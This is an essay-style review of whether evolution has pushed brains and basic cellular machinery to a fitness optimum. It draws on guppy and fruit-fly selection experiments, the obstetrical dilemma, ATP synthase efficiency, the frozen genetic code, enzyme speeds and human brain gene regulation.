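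Large-brained guppies had fewer offspring, but they survived better when they lived with predators, and large-brained males had more pronounced sexual traits, which may help them attract mates. The number of offspring alone therefore does not show which guppies are fitter. The brain size that leads to the most descendants probably depends on how dangerous the stream is and how much food it contains. The experiment also compared large-brained fish with small-brained fish rather than with ordinary guppies, so part of the difference in offspring may exist because the small-brained fish were unusually fertile.

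*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* takes the speed of the change as a sign that the necessary gene variants were already present in the population. If wild guppies could have evolved larger brains within a few generations but did not, larger brains probably brought them little or no net advantage. This is good evidence, though not proof, that guppy brains are near a fitness optimum for the conditions they live in.

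Better learning has a drawback in fruit flies, even when nobody deliberately selects for brain size. The biologists Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki gave flies two fruit-flavoured jellies on which to lay eggs and made one of them bitter. Later they offered both jellies without the bitter taste and bred only from eggs laid on the one that had never been bitter, so flies that remembered which jelly to avoid left more descendants. Learning improved over the generations. *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2003) reports that the larvae of these better learners did worse than those of unselected flies when they had to compete for food.

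The trade-off also appears when flies are selected for traits other than learning. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) reports that young flies from long-lived lines learned almost 40% less well than normal, although the difference disappeared with age. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies that had adapted to poor food also evolved weaker learning. Nobody had selected against learning in either case, which makes it less likely that the trade-off came from some accident in the original breeding.

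But the cost varies among species. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps bred for fast learning. They lived as long as other wasps, grew as large, and had as many young. The only sign of a cost was that learning slowly declined once selection stopped. *The quick are the dead* recounts that, among worms selected for learning about smells, males survived less well but fathered more offspring. In its own study of wild pheasants, the birds that were slower to unlearn an old association lived longer.

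*Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* sets out three general explanations for why most animals learn only moderately well: selection may not favour better learning, animals may lack the heritable variation for it, or the costs may exceed the benefits. The guppies, flies and wasps clearly had the variation, since selection worked. That leaves costs or a lack of benefits. Laboratory experiments are better at revealing costs than benefits, because flies kept in bottles have little use for what they learn.

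Such experiments may also exaggerate the permanent drawbacks. They run for a limited number of generations and use whatever variants happen to be common, including ones with harmful side effects. Bostrom and colleagues point out that over longer periods, selection usually favors other genes that reduce those side effects. Results in fish also may not apply to people. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped develop the idea that large brains evolved at the expense of guts, told National Geographic that she was wary of extending the guppy result to other species and wanted to see similar work in mammals such as mice.

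### Energy and growth in childhood

We can roughly estimate how much more energy a larger human brain would need, though we can't breed people to test it. The brain uses a fifth of an adult's resting energy and well over half of a newborn's. If its energy use rises in proportion to its size, a brain 10% larger would add about 2% to an adult's resting needs and at least 6% to a newborn's. The adult would need about 35 to 40 more kilocalories a day, less than half an apple. The baby's extra energy would all have to come through the mother, who also needs food for herself and perhaps for older children.

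Even a small extra need for food, such as half an apple a day, would matter most during shortages. In a bad season, an animal can stop breeding or use up its fat, but it can't shut down its brain. Ancestors whose brains used more energy would have run out of reserves slightly sooner in each shortage, and their infants sooner still.

Energy that goes to the brain is also unavailable for building the rest of the body. Human children grow slowly and mature late compared with chimpanzees, which spreads the energy needed for growth over more years and leaves time for learning. But a longer childhood also gives a child more time to die before becoming a parent. Suppose that 1% of children die each year, a plausible rate for older children in hunter-gatherer societies. Five extra years of childhood would then reduce the number who survive to adulthood by about 5%, a strong disadvantage by the standards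 of natural selection. In rich countries today, only about one in 10,000 older children dies each year, so the same delay would reduce the number of survivors by about 0.05%.

No one knows whether a more intelligent human would need five more years to grow up, or any extra time. But the calculation shows that the disadvantage of a slow childhood has shrunk about a hundredfold without any change in the brain.

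### Does the pelvis limit the size of the head?

Birth is the most familiar example of a limit on the human brain, and Hills and Hertwig use it to introduce the idea of trade-offs. The traditional account, called the obstetrical dilemma, holds that walking upright requires a narrow pelvis, but giving birth to a large-brained baby requires a wide one. In this account, selection led to a compromise in which babies are born early, with small and undeveloped brains, and still barely fit through. Nelson (2016), in *The Obstetrical Dilemma*, reviews the case for this account and finds much of it doubtful.

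Some evidence supports the account. Babies' heads reach the size limit of the birth canal, difficult births were a serious danger before modern medicine, and human newborns are unusually helpless. The psychologists Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd went further and suggested that helpless babies helped make adults intelligent. In their model, the process reinforces itself because babies who need more care do better with cleverer parents, cleverer parents have larger brains, and larger brains require earlier births, which make babies more helpless still.

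Nelson objects that the same model can also run in the opposite direction, towards smaller brains and longer pregnancies, and that an early human ancestor might have been about equally likely to evolve in either direction. Piantadosi and Kidd accept that their model shows only that such a runaway process is logically possible. We therefore can't use it to determine whether the pelvis limited brain size.

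The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth argues instead that birth happens when the mother reaches her metabolic limit, whatever the width of her pelvis. In her account, a fetus's energy demands grow faster and faster, and after about nine months they would exceed the highest rate the mother's body can sustain. Human pregnancies last 38 weeks, compared with 32 to 34 in chimpanzees and about 37 in gorillas, and are longer than expected for a primate of human body size. Babies seem to be born early only when judged by how much their brains still have to grow. A human newborn's brain is about a third of its adult size, while a chimpanzee's is about 40%.

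The claim that wider hips would make walking inefficient is also in doubt. Nelson argues that small changes in gait could offset any loss of efficiency, and that broad shoulders, as well as large heads, make birth difficult. Hips may have stayed narrow for another reason, such as that a wider birth canal leaves a larger opening for the pelvic floor muscles to support. The pelvic and metabolic explanations can also both be right, since a pelvis needs to be only as wide as the largest head that the mother's metabolism can produce. If the metabolic limit came first, there would have been little selection for a wider pelvis, and heads would fit tightly even though the pelvis had not limited their growth.

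For a human newborn's brain to be 40% of adult size, like a chimpanzee's, it would have to be about 520 cubic centimetres instead of about 400. If the head kept its shape, it would need to be only about 9% larger in each direction. That increase could easily make a difficult birth fatal, but it would not obviously make birth mechanically impossible.

Neither explanation limits adults much. About two thirds of the brain's growth in volume happens after birth, when the pelvis no longer matters, so selection could have favoured more growth in those years without changing the newborn's head. Children would then have needed more food and more time to grow up. Brain size is also only weakly related to ability. Nelson cites a combined analysis in which differences in brain volume accounted for only about 6% of the variation in intelligence between people, so a limit on head size would not necessarily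 limit intelligence.

### Which costs still apply?

A trait has drawbacks below its fitness optimum as well as at it, so the drawbacks of human intelligence don't show that it is exactly at its optimum. In the earlier table, for example, a brain at level 16 already had substantial drawbacks, yet selection still favoured a cleverer one. The guppy experiment comes close to showing that a slightly larger brain would bring guppies no net gain, but no comparable measurement exists for people.

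Even if human ancestors had the optimal level of intelligence, more might still be beneficial now. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, propose a test for such cases called the evolutionary optimality challenge. Anyone who proposes to improve the human body or mind should first explain why, if the change is really an improvement, people have not already evolved it. If there is no good answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer: altered trade-offs, evolutionary incapacity and value discordance.

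Altered trade-offs are the most promising answer for brain size and energy use. Most people in rich countries have more food than they need, caesarean sections can deliver babies whose heads are too big for the birth canal, and a long childhood is much safer than it was. Bostrom and Sandberg think that a modest increase in brain growth before birth, or a slightly longer period of growth in infancy, could pass the test, because the drawbacks that held such changes back would now be small.

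This answer works only for costs that food and medicine can reduce. If Dunsworth is right about birth, plentiful food would not raise the rate at which a mother's body can supply energy to a fetus, so growth after birth would be easier to extend than growth before it. Food also would not remove the need to balance focus against flexibility. Bostrom and Sandberg are cautious about drugs that reduce sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and its other functions are poorly understood.

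Evolutionary incapacity means selection could not have produced the improvement, or has not had time to. A brain might use less energy if silicon chips did part of its work, to take Bostrom and colleagues' example, but living cells have no way to evolve high-performance chips. Or there might be a more efficient arrangement of neurons that evolution can't reach in small steps. Selection may also have had too little time. In the roughly 400 generations since farming began, a mutation with a 0.1% advantage that started in one person in 10,000 would have reached only about 1.5 in 10,000. So even if farming had provided enough food to support bigger brains, new mutations for them would still be rare, although selection on common variants could have increased brain size much faster.

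The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan criticised the challenge for assuming that evolution produces optimal designs. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the challenge is meant to find where evolution falls short, and that overrating evolution would only make people too cautious. That is a fair defence of a safety check, but it also means that failing the check is weak evidence of a limit. If nobody can explain why people lack some mental ability, the ability may have a serious hidden drawback, or people may lack it because of an undiscovered accident of history.

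The last answer, value discordance, applies even if the old drawbacks remain. Selection favors traits that lead to more surviving offspring, while people care about many other things and often choose to have fewer children than they could. Someone might happily accept a larger appetite, a later adulthood or a smaller family in exchange for a better memory or a quicker mind. Selection would work against a brain that left people with 5% fewer children, but a couple who planned to have two children anyway might never notice.

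## Why have the basic mechanisms of the cell changed so little?

Lenski's bacteria kept getting fitter, but their most basic machinery works much as it did about 4 billion years ago, and human cells use nearly the same machinery. If this machinery stopped changing because it is as good as it can be, then selection sometimes reaches a limit. But it may also have stopped changing because so much else depends on it, or because further improvements would hardly affect how many offspring an organism has.

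### What all cells share

Biologists call a feature conserved when it is nearly the same in distantly related species because selection has removed changes to it. Four conserved features do most of the basic work of a cell:

- The genetic code is the table by which cells translate genes into proteins. A cell reads a gene three letters at a time, and each of the 64 possible triplets, called codons, stands for "stop" or for one of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.
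- The ribosome is the molecular machine that moves along an RNA copy of a gene and joins the matching amino acids into a chain.
- ATP synthase is the rotating enzyme that makes the energy carrier ATP from a flow of protons across a membrane.
- Central metabolism is the network of reactions that turns food into energy and building materials.

Cells probably share these features because they inherited them from one ancestor, the last universal common ancestor. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* dates it to about 4.2 billion years ago (range 4.09 to 4.33 billion). The method uses genes that had duplicated before this ancestor lived. Both copies passed through the same later splits between lineages, so they give two estimates of each split's date. The researchers calibrated these estimates with microbial fossils and chemical traces in rocks. The result depends on extrapolating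 beyond the oldest secure fossils, and *A consensus view of the proteome of the last universal common ancestor* says only that the ancestor lived more than 3.5 billion years ago.

This ancestor was already a complex cell. The dating study estimates that it had about 2,600 proteins, as many as some modern bacteria. *The Landscape of the Emergence of Life* describes it as having DNA, ribosomes, all 20 amino acids and membranes that captured energy. Its metabolism is less certain. Even for ATP synthase, different computer methods trace different parts of the enzyme back to the ancestor, as Delaye (2024) points out in *The Unfinished Reconstructed Nature of the Last Universal Common Ancestor*. The general design is ancient, but many of its details may be more recent.

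### Three explanations for stability

Each explanation for this stability makes a prediction that researchers can check:

- The mechanism may be near a physical limit. Measurements should then find that it performs almost as well as physics allows.
- The mechanism may be locked in, because other parts depend on it and any small change does harm. Changes should then be more common where fewer parts depend on it, and engineers who change all the dependent parts together should be able to alter it.
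- The remaining improvements may be too small for selection to act on, because they fall below the drift barrier. Performance should then be well short of the physical limit, and should come closest to it where it matters most to survival and reproduction.

More than one explanation can be true of the same mechanism. A locked-in design could also happen to be an excellent one.

### ATP synthase is close to a physical limit

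A ring of identical subunits in ATP synthase carries protons across the membrane, one per subunit on each turn. The ring turns a shaft, and each full turn produces three molecules of ATP. The ring in *E. coli* has ten subunits, so the bacterium uses 10/3, or about 3.3, protons for each ATP.

With a typical drive of 170 millivolts, a mole of protons crossing the membrane releases about 16.4 kilojoules, so the 3.3 moles used to make a mole of ATP release about 55 kilojoules. Making that ATP in a living cell takes about 50 kilojoules. On these figures, the enzyme captures about 91% of the available energy, and even a perfect replacement would save only the remaining 9%.

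Experiments on single enzymes agree with this estimate. In 1998 Ryohei Yasuda and colleagues attached a long filament to the shaft and ran the ATP-making half of the enzyme in reverse, so that it used up ATP and turned the filament through water. Each ATP produced a third of a turn and about 80 piconewton-nanometres of work. Breaking down one ATP in a cell releases about 83, so almost none of the energy was lost. The result applies only to half of the enzyme, turning slowly against a heavy load.

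An enzyme that makes ATP has to be less than 100% efficient to be useful to a cell, because some energy must be lost to keep the reaction moving forward. At 100%, the forward and backward reactions would balance, and the enzyme would break down ATP as fast as it made it.

Yudkowsky suggests that selection may have favoured near-perfect efficiency in ATP synthase more strongly than in almost anything else in biology. This is plausible, since nearly everything a cell does uses ATP. Even if a 1% saving in energy raised the number of offspring by only 0.01%, selection in a large population of microbes could easily act on that advantage.

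But the number of protons per turn has changed during evolution. The table shows the smallest drive that could produce ATP in three organisms, assuming that making it takes 50 kilojoules per mole in each.

| Organism | Protons per turn | Protons per ATP | Smallest drive needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle | 8 | 2.7 | 194 millivolts |
| *E. coli* | 10 | 3.3 | 155 millivolts |
| Spinach (chloroplasts) | 14 | 4.7 | 111 millivolts |

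An ATP synthase with a small ring makes more ATP from the same number of protons, while one with a large ring can work when the force driving the protons is weaker. The best size depends on how the organism lives. Selection has evidently been able to alter this enzyme where a change was useful, yet the rotating mechanism has stayed the same, which fits the idea that replacing it would have gained little.

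ATP synthase is highly efficient, but the whole energy system is less so because cells also lose energy before protons reach the enzyme, for example when protons leak back across the membrane.

### The genetic code is largely locked in

In 1968 Francis Crick proposed that the genetic code was a "frozen accident". He suggested that chance partly determined which amino acid each codon first stood for. Once cells had many proteins, he argued, changing the meaning of any codon would have altered most of those proteins at once and killed the cell.

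Later work on *E. coli* suggests how widespread the damage would be. Researchers who removed seven codons from its genome had to replace more than 101,000 copies, an average of about 14,000 per codon. *E. coli* has roughly 4,000 genes, so changing the meaning of one of these codons would affect more than three places per gene on average.

Natural exceptions to the genetic code support Crick's explanation. *Inclusion of the fitness sharing technique in an evolutionary algorithm* mentions the different code in mitochondria. Human mitochondria have a separate genome with only 13 genes for proteins, so changing the code there does far less damage. Some single-celled organisms with much larger genomes have also reassigned stop codons, but a gene normally needs only one stop codon. The code is therefore easier to change where fewer things depend on it, as lock-in predicts.

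A frozen code could still be a good one. Codons that differ by one letter often stand for the same amino acid or for chemically similar ones, so many copying and reading mistakes do little harm. In *The genetic code is one in a million* (1998), Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst compared the natural code with a million random alternatives. They kept its groups of codons but shuffled the amino acids among them, then calculated how much an average error would change an amino acid's polarity, a property that affects how it interacts with water. When they allowed for the kinds of error most common in cells, only one of the million codes did better than the natural one.

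This makes the natural code very good, but far from the best possible. There are 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, ways to assign 20 amino acids to 20 groups of codons. If one in a million is better than the natural code, there are about 2.4 trillion better ones. The estimate is rough because it rests on finding a single better code. *Exceptional error minimization in putative primordial genetic codes* (Novozhilov and Koonin, 2009) likewise describes the code as highly but not optimally resistant to errors.

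The code's good layout may not even result from selection for resistance to errors. *Genetic Code Evolution Reveals the Neutral Emergence of Mutational Robustness* simulated a code that began with few amino acids and grew. Each new amino acid was the one most similar to one already in the code, and it took over related codons. This rule alone produced codes that resisted errors better than the natural one, on two measures of similarity. Real codes may not have followed the rule so closely, but the simulation shows that a one-in-a-million layout doesn't prove that selection tested a million alternatives.

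Miyachi and Ichihashi (2026), in *Experimental verification of the error minimization theory using non-standard genetic codes*, tested the effect of errors in the laboratory. They built ten alternative codes in a cell-free mixture by assigning three amino acids to new codons. Under each code they produced three proteins from genes with few mutations and from genes with many. The mutations reduced the proteins' activity by about the same proportion under all the codes. If the layout of the code mattered much, they should have done more damage under the worse ones.

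The experiment tested only part of the possible range. On the polarity measure, the closest to the one Freeland and Hurst used, the ten codes covered 18% of the range found among a million random codes. They covered 38% of the range for amino acid size and 51% for attraction to water. The experiment also could not have detected an advantage of one in a million, although selection can act on advantages that small in large bacterial populations. The results are therefore better evidence that cells could survive with a moderately worse code than that the natural layout brings no benefit.

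### Bacteria with fewer codons

The most direct test of lock-in is to change a whole genome at once. Jason Chin's group at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge did this with Syn61, a strain of *E. coli* with a synthetic genome of four million letters. According to *Total synthesis of Escherichia coli with a recoded genome* (2019), the group replaced every known copy of two amino acid codons and one stop codon, 18,214 in all, with codons of the same meaning. The bacteria could then survive without a previously essential transfer RNA, one of the molecules that bring amino acids to the ribosome.

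The same laboratory followed this with Syn57 in 2025. MRC LMB's *Syn57 represents a new chapter in the genetic code of life* explains that the group removed four of the six codons for serine, two of the four for alanine, and one stop codon. They built the genome in 38 fragments of about 100,000 letters and tested each fragment in living bacteria to find where the new DNA failed or slowed growth. They fixed these problems by, for example, separating overlapping genes or choosing different replacement codons. The finished bacteria use 55 codons for the 20 amino acids instead of the usual 61.

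These strains show that cells do not need the full code, and that the code can be changed if thousands of matching changes are made together. They don't show that the shorter code is better. The researchers also didn't give any codon a new meaning in these steps, so the remaining codons stand for the same amino acids as before.

Codons with the same meaning are also less interchangeable than Crick's argument assumes. *Synthetic genomes unveil the effects of synonymous recoding* describes another project, which designed its own 57-codon *E. coli* genome. Many of the codon replacements accidentally created new sites where cells start copying DNA into RNA, and the unwanted RNA disrupted other genes. A natural change of code would therefore have to avoid these side effects as well as faulty proteins.

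Slow growth in a recoded strain can have causes other than the new code. An earlier strain of *E. coli* that lacked one of the stop codons grew poorly at first but improved as it evolved in the laboratory. Some of the helpful mutations corrected problems caused by the missing stop codon, others repaired accidental damage from the editing, and some would have helped ordinary bacteria too.

Whether a different genetic code would be better depends on what it is for. *Refactoring the Genetic Code for Increased Evolvability* used a computer to find new meanings for seven codons that engineers planned to remove from *E. coli*. With the best set, single-letter mutations could lead to 7.7% more different amino acids, which might help proteins evolve faster. But a code that makes mutations more varied will also tend to make harmful mutations worse.

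### Most enzymes are far below the physical limit

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and two numbers describe how well they work. The first, the turnover number or kcat, is how many molecules one enzyme can convert per second when it has an unlimited supply of them. The second is kcat/KM, where KM is the concentration of those molecules at which the enzyme reaches half its top speed. When the molecules are scarce, multiplying kcat/KM by their concentration gives the number of reactions one enzyme carries out per second.

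An enzyme can't convert molecules faster than they drift into it. This diffusion limit caps kcat/KM at about 10⁸ to 10⁹ per second for each mole per litre. If the starting molecule is scarce, at 10 millionths of a mole per litre, an enzyme with a kcat/KM of 10⁵ would convert one molecule per second, while an enzyme at the diffusion limit could convert 1,000 to 10,000.

Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues (2011), in *The Moderately Efficient Enzyme*, collected published measurements for several thousand enzymes and found that the typical one is close to the slower of these two cases. The medians are about 10⁵ for kcat/KM and about 10 reactions per second for kcat, according to *Median kcat/KM number for the entire data set of enzymes*, an entry in BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements. The theoretical limit for kcat is 1 to 10 million per second.

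A few enzymes come close to the diffusion limit. A textbook table from Macmillan includes triose phosphate isomerase, at 2.4 × 10⁸, and fumarase, at 1.6 × 10⁸. Both belong to central metabolism, so even within this ancient network, some enzymes are close to a physical limit while most are not.

Enzymes are generally faster where speed is more useful. According to BioNumbers, the survey's median kcat was 79 per second for the central reactions that process carbohydrates and energy, but 2.5 per second for secondary metabolism, which makes substances such as pigments and toxins that a cell doesn't need for basic growth. One would expect this thirtyfold difference if selection stopped improving an enzyme once more speed barely helped the organism.

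An experiment with DHFR, an enzyme *E. coli* needs to make DNA, shows how this can happen. *Protein Homeostasis Imposes a Barrier on Functional Integration of Horizontally Transferred Genes* replaced the bacterium's DHFR with versions from other bacteria. Strains with less DHFR activity than normal grew more slowly, but strains with more did not necessarily grow faster. The paper fits these results with a curve in which growth is proportional to D/(b + D), where D is the amount of the enzyme multiplied by its kcat/KM, and b is the activity that gives half the maximum growth. On this curve, doubling the activity raises growth by a fraction b/(b + 2D).

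| Activity (D), in multiples of b | Growth, as a share of the maximum | Gain from doubling the activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 0.005% |

In a species with an effective population size of 10,000, the last of these gains is at the drift barrier, even if the enzyme could physically work a thousand times faster. *Modeling genome-wide enzyme evolution predicts strong epistasis underlying catalytic turnover rates* simulated the evolution of many enzymes together and found a similar effect. Growth levelled off near 0.5 per hour, or one division every 83 minutes, even though the model set no upper limit on the speed of most enzymes.

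Mutation can also keep enzymes below their best speed, because random changes are more likely to damage a well-adapted protein than to improve it. Lynch (2018), in *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*, calculated where a trait settles when selection, mutation and drift act on it for a very long time. The trait's average can remain some distance from the optimum, and the distance depends on the effective population size. Two species can therefore have enzymes of different speeds even when selection favours the same speed in both.

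But drift is a poor explanation for slow enzymes in bacteria, whose effective population sizes reach about a billion according to Lynch. If an enzyme that makes up 0.1% of a bacterium's protein worked twice as fast, the cell would need half as much of it and could use the other 0.05% for growth. An advantage near 0.05% would be about a million times the drift barrier. Unless the cell never uses the enzyme's full capacity, selection should still favour a faster version.

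Something else must hold many bacterial enzymes back. *How far can you go?*, a 2026 review of enzyme evolution, argues that most enzymes could in principle become as fast as the few near the diffusion limit, but that they either had little selection for speed or became stuck at local optima. The claim that most could become that fast is speculative. The diffusion limit is the same for every enzyme of similar size, but some reactions are chemically much harder than others, and a faster enzyme might be less accurate or harder for the cell to control. An enzyme far below the limit could therefore still be close to the best possible for its reaction.

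### Is rubisco as good as it can be?

Biologists have argued over this possibility for rubisco, the enzyme that plants, algae and many bacteria use to build carbon dioxide into sugars. Not all life has it, but it is ancient and important. It is also slow. JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, says that rubisco processes about three molecules of carbon dioxide per second, and that plants make up for this by having so much of it that it accounts for about half the protein in their leaves. In many plants, roughly one reaction in four uses oxygen instead of carbon dioxide, and the plant has to use energy to correct for this.

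In 2006 Guillaume Tcherkez, Graham Farquhar and John Andrews argued that rubisco may nevertheless be nearly perfect. Carbon dioxide and oxygen are small molecules with few features that an enzyme could use to tell them apart. They proposed that rubisco distinguishes them late in the reaction, when the carbon dioxide has almost become part of the product. This requires the enzyme to hold the product tightly, which slows the next step. If so, a more selective rubisco would have to be slower, and the enzyme would lie on a Pareto front between speed and accuracy.

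The first evidence for this trade-off came from only about 20 species. In 2019, Avi Flamholz and colleagues repeated the comparison with about 300 and found a much weaker link between greater accuracy and lower speed. Yet almost all the enzymes still carried out between 1 and 10 reactions per second. The researchers concluded that chemistry does constrain rubisco tightly, but not quite in the way earlier work had supposed.

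Jacques Bouvier and colleagues raised a different objection in 2021. Closely related plants have similar rubiscos because they inherited them, so treating each species as separate evidence exaggerates any trade-off. After correcting for ancestry, Bouvier's team found weak trade-offs and concluded that evolutionary history had limited the enzyme more than chemistry had. Tcherkez and Farquhar replied that the conditions for photosynthesis explain most of the differences. The two explanations are hard to separate because related plants often live under similar conditions.

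Some plants have improved photosynthesis by changing the conditions in which the enzyme rubisco works. Maize and sugar cane concentrate carbon dioxide in the cells that contain rubisco, so the enzyme reacts with oxygen less often. Their rubisco is usually faster and less selective than that of other plants, as a trade-off between speed and selectivity predicts. This comparison makes some trade-off likely, but it doesn't show that rubisco has reached the best possible combination of the two. Plants may have evolved ways to concentrate carbon dioxide because no better enzyme was possible, or because small evolutionary steps couldn't produce one.

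### When is stability evidence of an optimum?

A mechanism's long stability shows that the changes that arose were seldom useful enough to spread, but the mechanism may still be only a local optimum. Calling it the best possible also requires an independent estimate of the limit. Such estimates exist for energy conversion in ATP synthase and for the speed of a few enzymes, such as triose phosphate isomerase.

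It is harder to judge whether the core of the ribosome is near a limit. Selection for speed should be strong, since fast-growing bacteria devote a large share of their protein to ribosomes. A ribosome in *E. coli* adds up to about 20 amino acids per second, and human ribosomes are several times slower, so human ribosomes are not at the physical maximum. But greater speed may lead to more mistakes, and nobody has established the best possible combination of speed and accuracy. Every protein in the cell also depends on the ribosome, so its core is probably locked in whether or not it is near a limit.

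Central metabolism is easier to alter piece by piece, because a cell can often improve one enzyme without replacing the others. Its typical enzyme is still thousands of times slower than the theoretical maximum. The network has kept its ancient reactions, but this is little evidence that each enzyme is as good as it could be.

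## What has kept changing in brains, and are they therefore short of an optimum?

Neurons use the same ancient machinery as other cells, and most of the parts that seem special to neurons are older than any brain. Brains later changed mainly in how many neurons they have, how long they grow, how they connect and how active their genes are. If a mechanism stops changing once it reaches its optimum, brains that were still changing had not reached theirs. Whether this reasoning works depends on what changed in brains and why.

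### The ancient parts of a neuron

A neuron sends a pulse by opening ion channels, proteins that let charged atoms such as sodium and potassium cross its membrane. *From damage response to action potentials* dates the kind of channel that starts a pulse to before the last common ancestor of all organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Choanoflagellates, the closest single-celled relatives of animals, have a sodium channel that was probably the template for the ones in animal nerves, according to *A governance of ion selectivity based on the occupancy of the "beacon"*.

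When a pulse reaches the end of an axon, the neuron releases chemical transmitters from tiny bubbles called vesicles. The transmitters cross a narrow gap to the next cell at a junction called a synapse. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* says this release machinery developed from older systems in which calcium controlled the release of vesicles. *Actomyosin organelle functions of SPIRE actin nucleators precede animal evolution* notes that choanoflagellates have relatives of the proteins that transport vesicles in neurons. The first transmitters were probably peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Faster, smaller transmitters followed about 550 to 600 million years ago, according to *Chemical multiplexing in the nervous system*.

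Some basic parts of the brain have stayed much the same across mammals. *Temperature dependence of HCN channel kinetics* compared mouse, rat and human HCN channels, which help to set how easily a neuron fires, under the same laboratory conditions and found that they responded to voltage in broadly similar ways. Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, finds that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has much the same types of neuron in marsupials as in placental mammals, with much the same electrical properties.

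But a conserved gene can behave differently in a different cell. The genes for the main sodium and potassium channels are also highly conserved, yet *Human voltage-gated Na+ and K+ channel properties underlie sustained fast AP signaling* found that the channels work quite differently in human and mouse neurons. Helper proteins or chemical modifications might explain this, but nobody has identified the cause.

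### Brain proteins have changed slowly

Wang, Chien and colleagues (2006), in *Rate of Evolution in Brain-Expressed Genes in Humans and Other Primates*, found that the proteins in human brains changed slowly, even though the brain itself changed quickly. They sequenced about 2,500 genes active in the brain of a macaque monkey and compared them with the human, chimpanzee and mouse versions.

Some DNA changes within a gene alter the protein, while others are silent because several codons stand for the same amino acid. Silent changes have little effect on fitness, so they build up at close to the mutation rate. Dividing the rate of protein-altering changes by the rate of silent ones gives a ratio near 1 if selection doesn't act on changes to the protein, and less than 1 if selection removes most of them. Between humans and macaques, the ratio was 0.133 for brain genes and 0.177 for all genes.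 Roughly speaking, selection removed 87% of the changes to brain proteins and 82% of those to proteins in general.

The ratio for brain genes was higher in humans and chimpanzees, at about 0.16, than in macaques, at 0.13, but so was the ratio for all genes. The difference is therefore not good evidence that brain genes in particular evolved faster in species with more advanced brains, as an earlier study had reported after comparing them with 99 other genes. Wang and colleagues point out that selection is less effective at removing slightly harmful changes in smaller populations, which would raise the ratio across all genes. When they divided by the average for all genes, brain genes had changed at 63% of the usual rate in humans, 70% in chimpanzees and 72% in macaques. The difference between humans and chimpanzees depends on which set of chimpanzee genes is used, so the safest conclusion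 is that the evolution of human brain proteins did not speed up.

Chung-I Wu, one of the researchers, told Scientific American (*Genes Expressed in Brain Evolving at a Medium Pace*) that the change was slow because proteins that interact with many others are harder to change, and the human brain has a great many interactions. *Network-based analysis reveals genetic diversity of human-brain expressed genes* (Ma, Yuan and Wang, 2026) offers some support. The brain genes that differ most between humans and macaques have a median of 5 known interaction partners, compared with 10 for brain genes in general. However, the same pattern holds throughout the genome, and many of the fast-changing genes are involved in immunity, so the finding is weak evidence about intelligence.

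The biologist Stephen Dorus raised a different objection in the same article. Much of the advance in primate brains happened over the last 25 million years, so a comparison of humans with chimpanzees would miss any burst of change in earlier primates. An average over thousands of genes can also hide a few important exceptions. Even so, Wang's results make it unlikely that human brains improved through widespread changes to their proteins.

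### Changes in gene regulation

Most of the known changes affect when and where genes are active. Biologists have found about 3,000 "human accelerated regions", stretches of DNA that hardly changed during most of mammalian evolution but then changed quickly in the human line. According to *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development*, they average 260 letters, and 96% lie outside protein-coding DNA. Almost half seem to be enhancers, which raise the activity of a gene. All the regions together make up only about one letter in 4,000 of the human genome.

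The long stability of these regions suggests that they do something useful, and a few experiments show what. One enhancer, HARE5, controls a gene involved in early brain growth. Mice that received the human version had more dividing precursor cells, a larger cortex and more densely packed neurons. The regions also tend to be active in cells that help the cortex grow. *3D epigenome of glial cell types in developing human cortex* studied outer radial glia, stem cells that are especially important for growth of the human cortex. About 1.35% of the regulatory stretches most characteristic of these cells overlapped an accelerated region, compared with 0.56% for another kind of cortical stem cell. The difference is clear, but the overlap was small in both kinds of cell.

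Useful regions of the genome can change quickly for reasons other than selection. When cells repair mismatched DNA while making eggs and sperm, they tend to favour the letters G and C over A and T, whatever the effect on the organism. This bias can spread a variant through a population much as selection would. *Interrogating the Regulatory Function of HAQERs during Human Cortical Development* examined the fastest-changing stretches of the human genome, including ones that had not been conserved before, and concluded that biased repair helped establish new gene switches active in the developing cortex. Some changes in human brains may therefore have spread without improving anything.

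### Extra copies of genes

Human ancestors also gained extra copies of several genes that affect brain growth. Many of these began as incomplete copies, which produce shortened proteins that interfere with the original protein or do something new. Real and colleagues describe three of them in *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*:

- NOTCH2NL keeps the stem cells of the cortex dividing for longer before they turn into neurons.
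- ARHGAP11B increases the number of cells that go on to produce neurons. *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes* dates it to about 5 million years ago.
- SRGAP2C slows the maturing of synapses and increases how many there are.

*Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that extra NOTCH2NL activity in developing mouse brains or in human precursor cells produced more precursors. When researchers removed two of the gene's copies from organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human stem cells, cells turned into neurons too early.

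A small change in when precursor cells start producing neurons can have a large effect on brain size. If every precursor cell divided once more beforehand, the number of neurons would double. A threefold increase would take an average of 1.6 extra rounds of division, because 2 to the power 1.6 is about 3. This growth requires no new kind of cell or way of sending signals, which may be why brain size could change while so much else stayed the same.

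Altering the copies can still be harmful. They lie in an unstable region of chromosome 1, and some people are missing part of that region or have an extra copy of that part. According to the same review, 72% of people missing the part have unusually small heads, and 42% of those with an extra copy have unusually large ones. These changes come with medical conditions and affect other genes in the region, so they don't show what one more copy of NOTCH2NL alone would do. But they give no sign that adding more of the same DNA would improve the brain.

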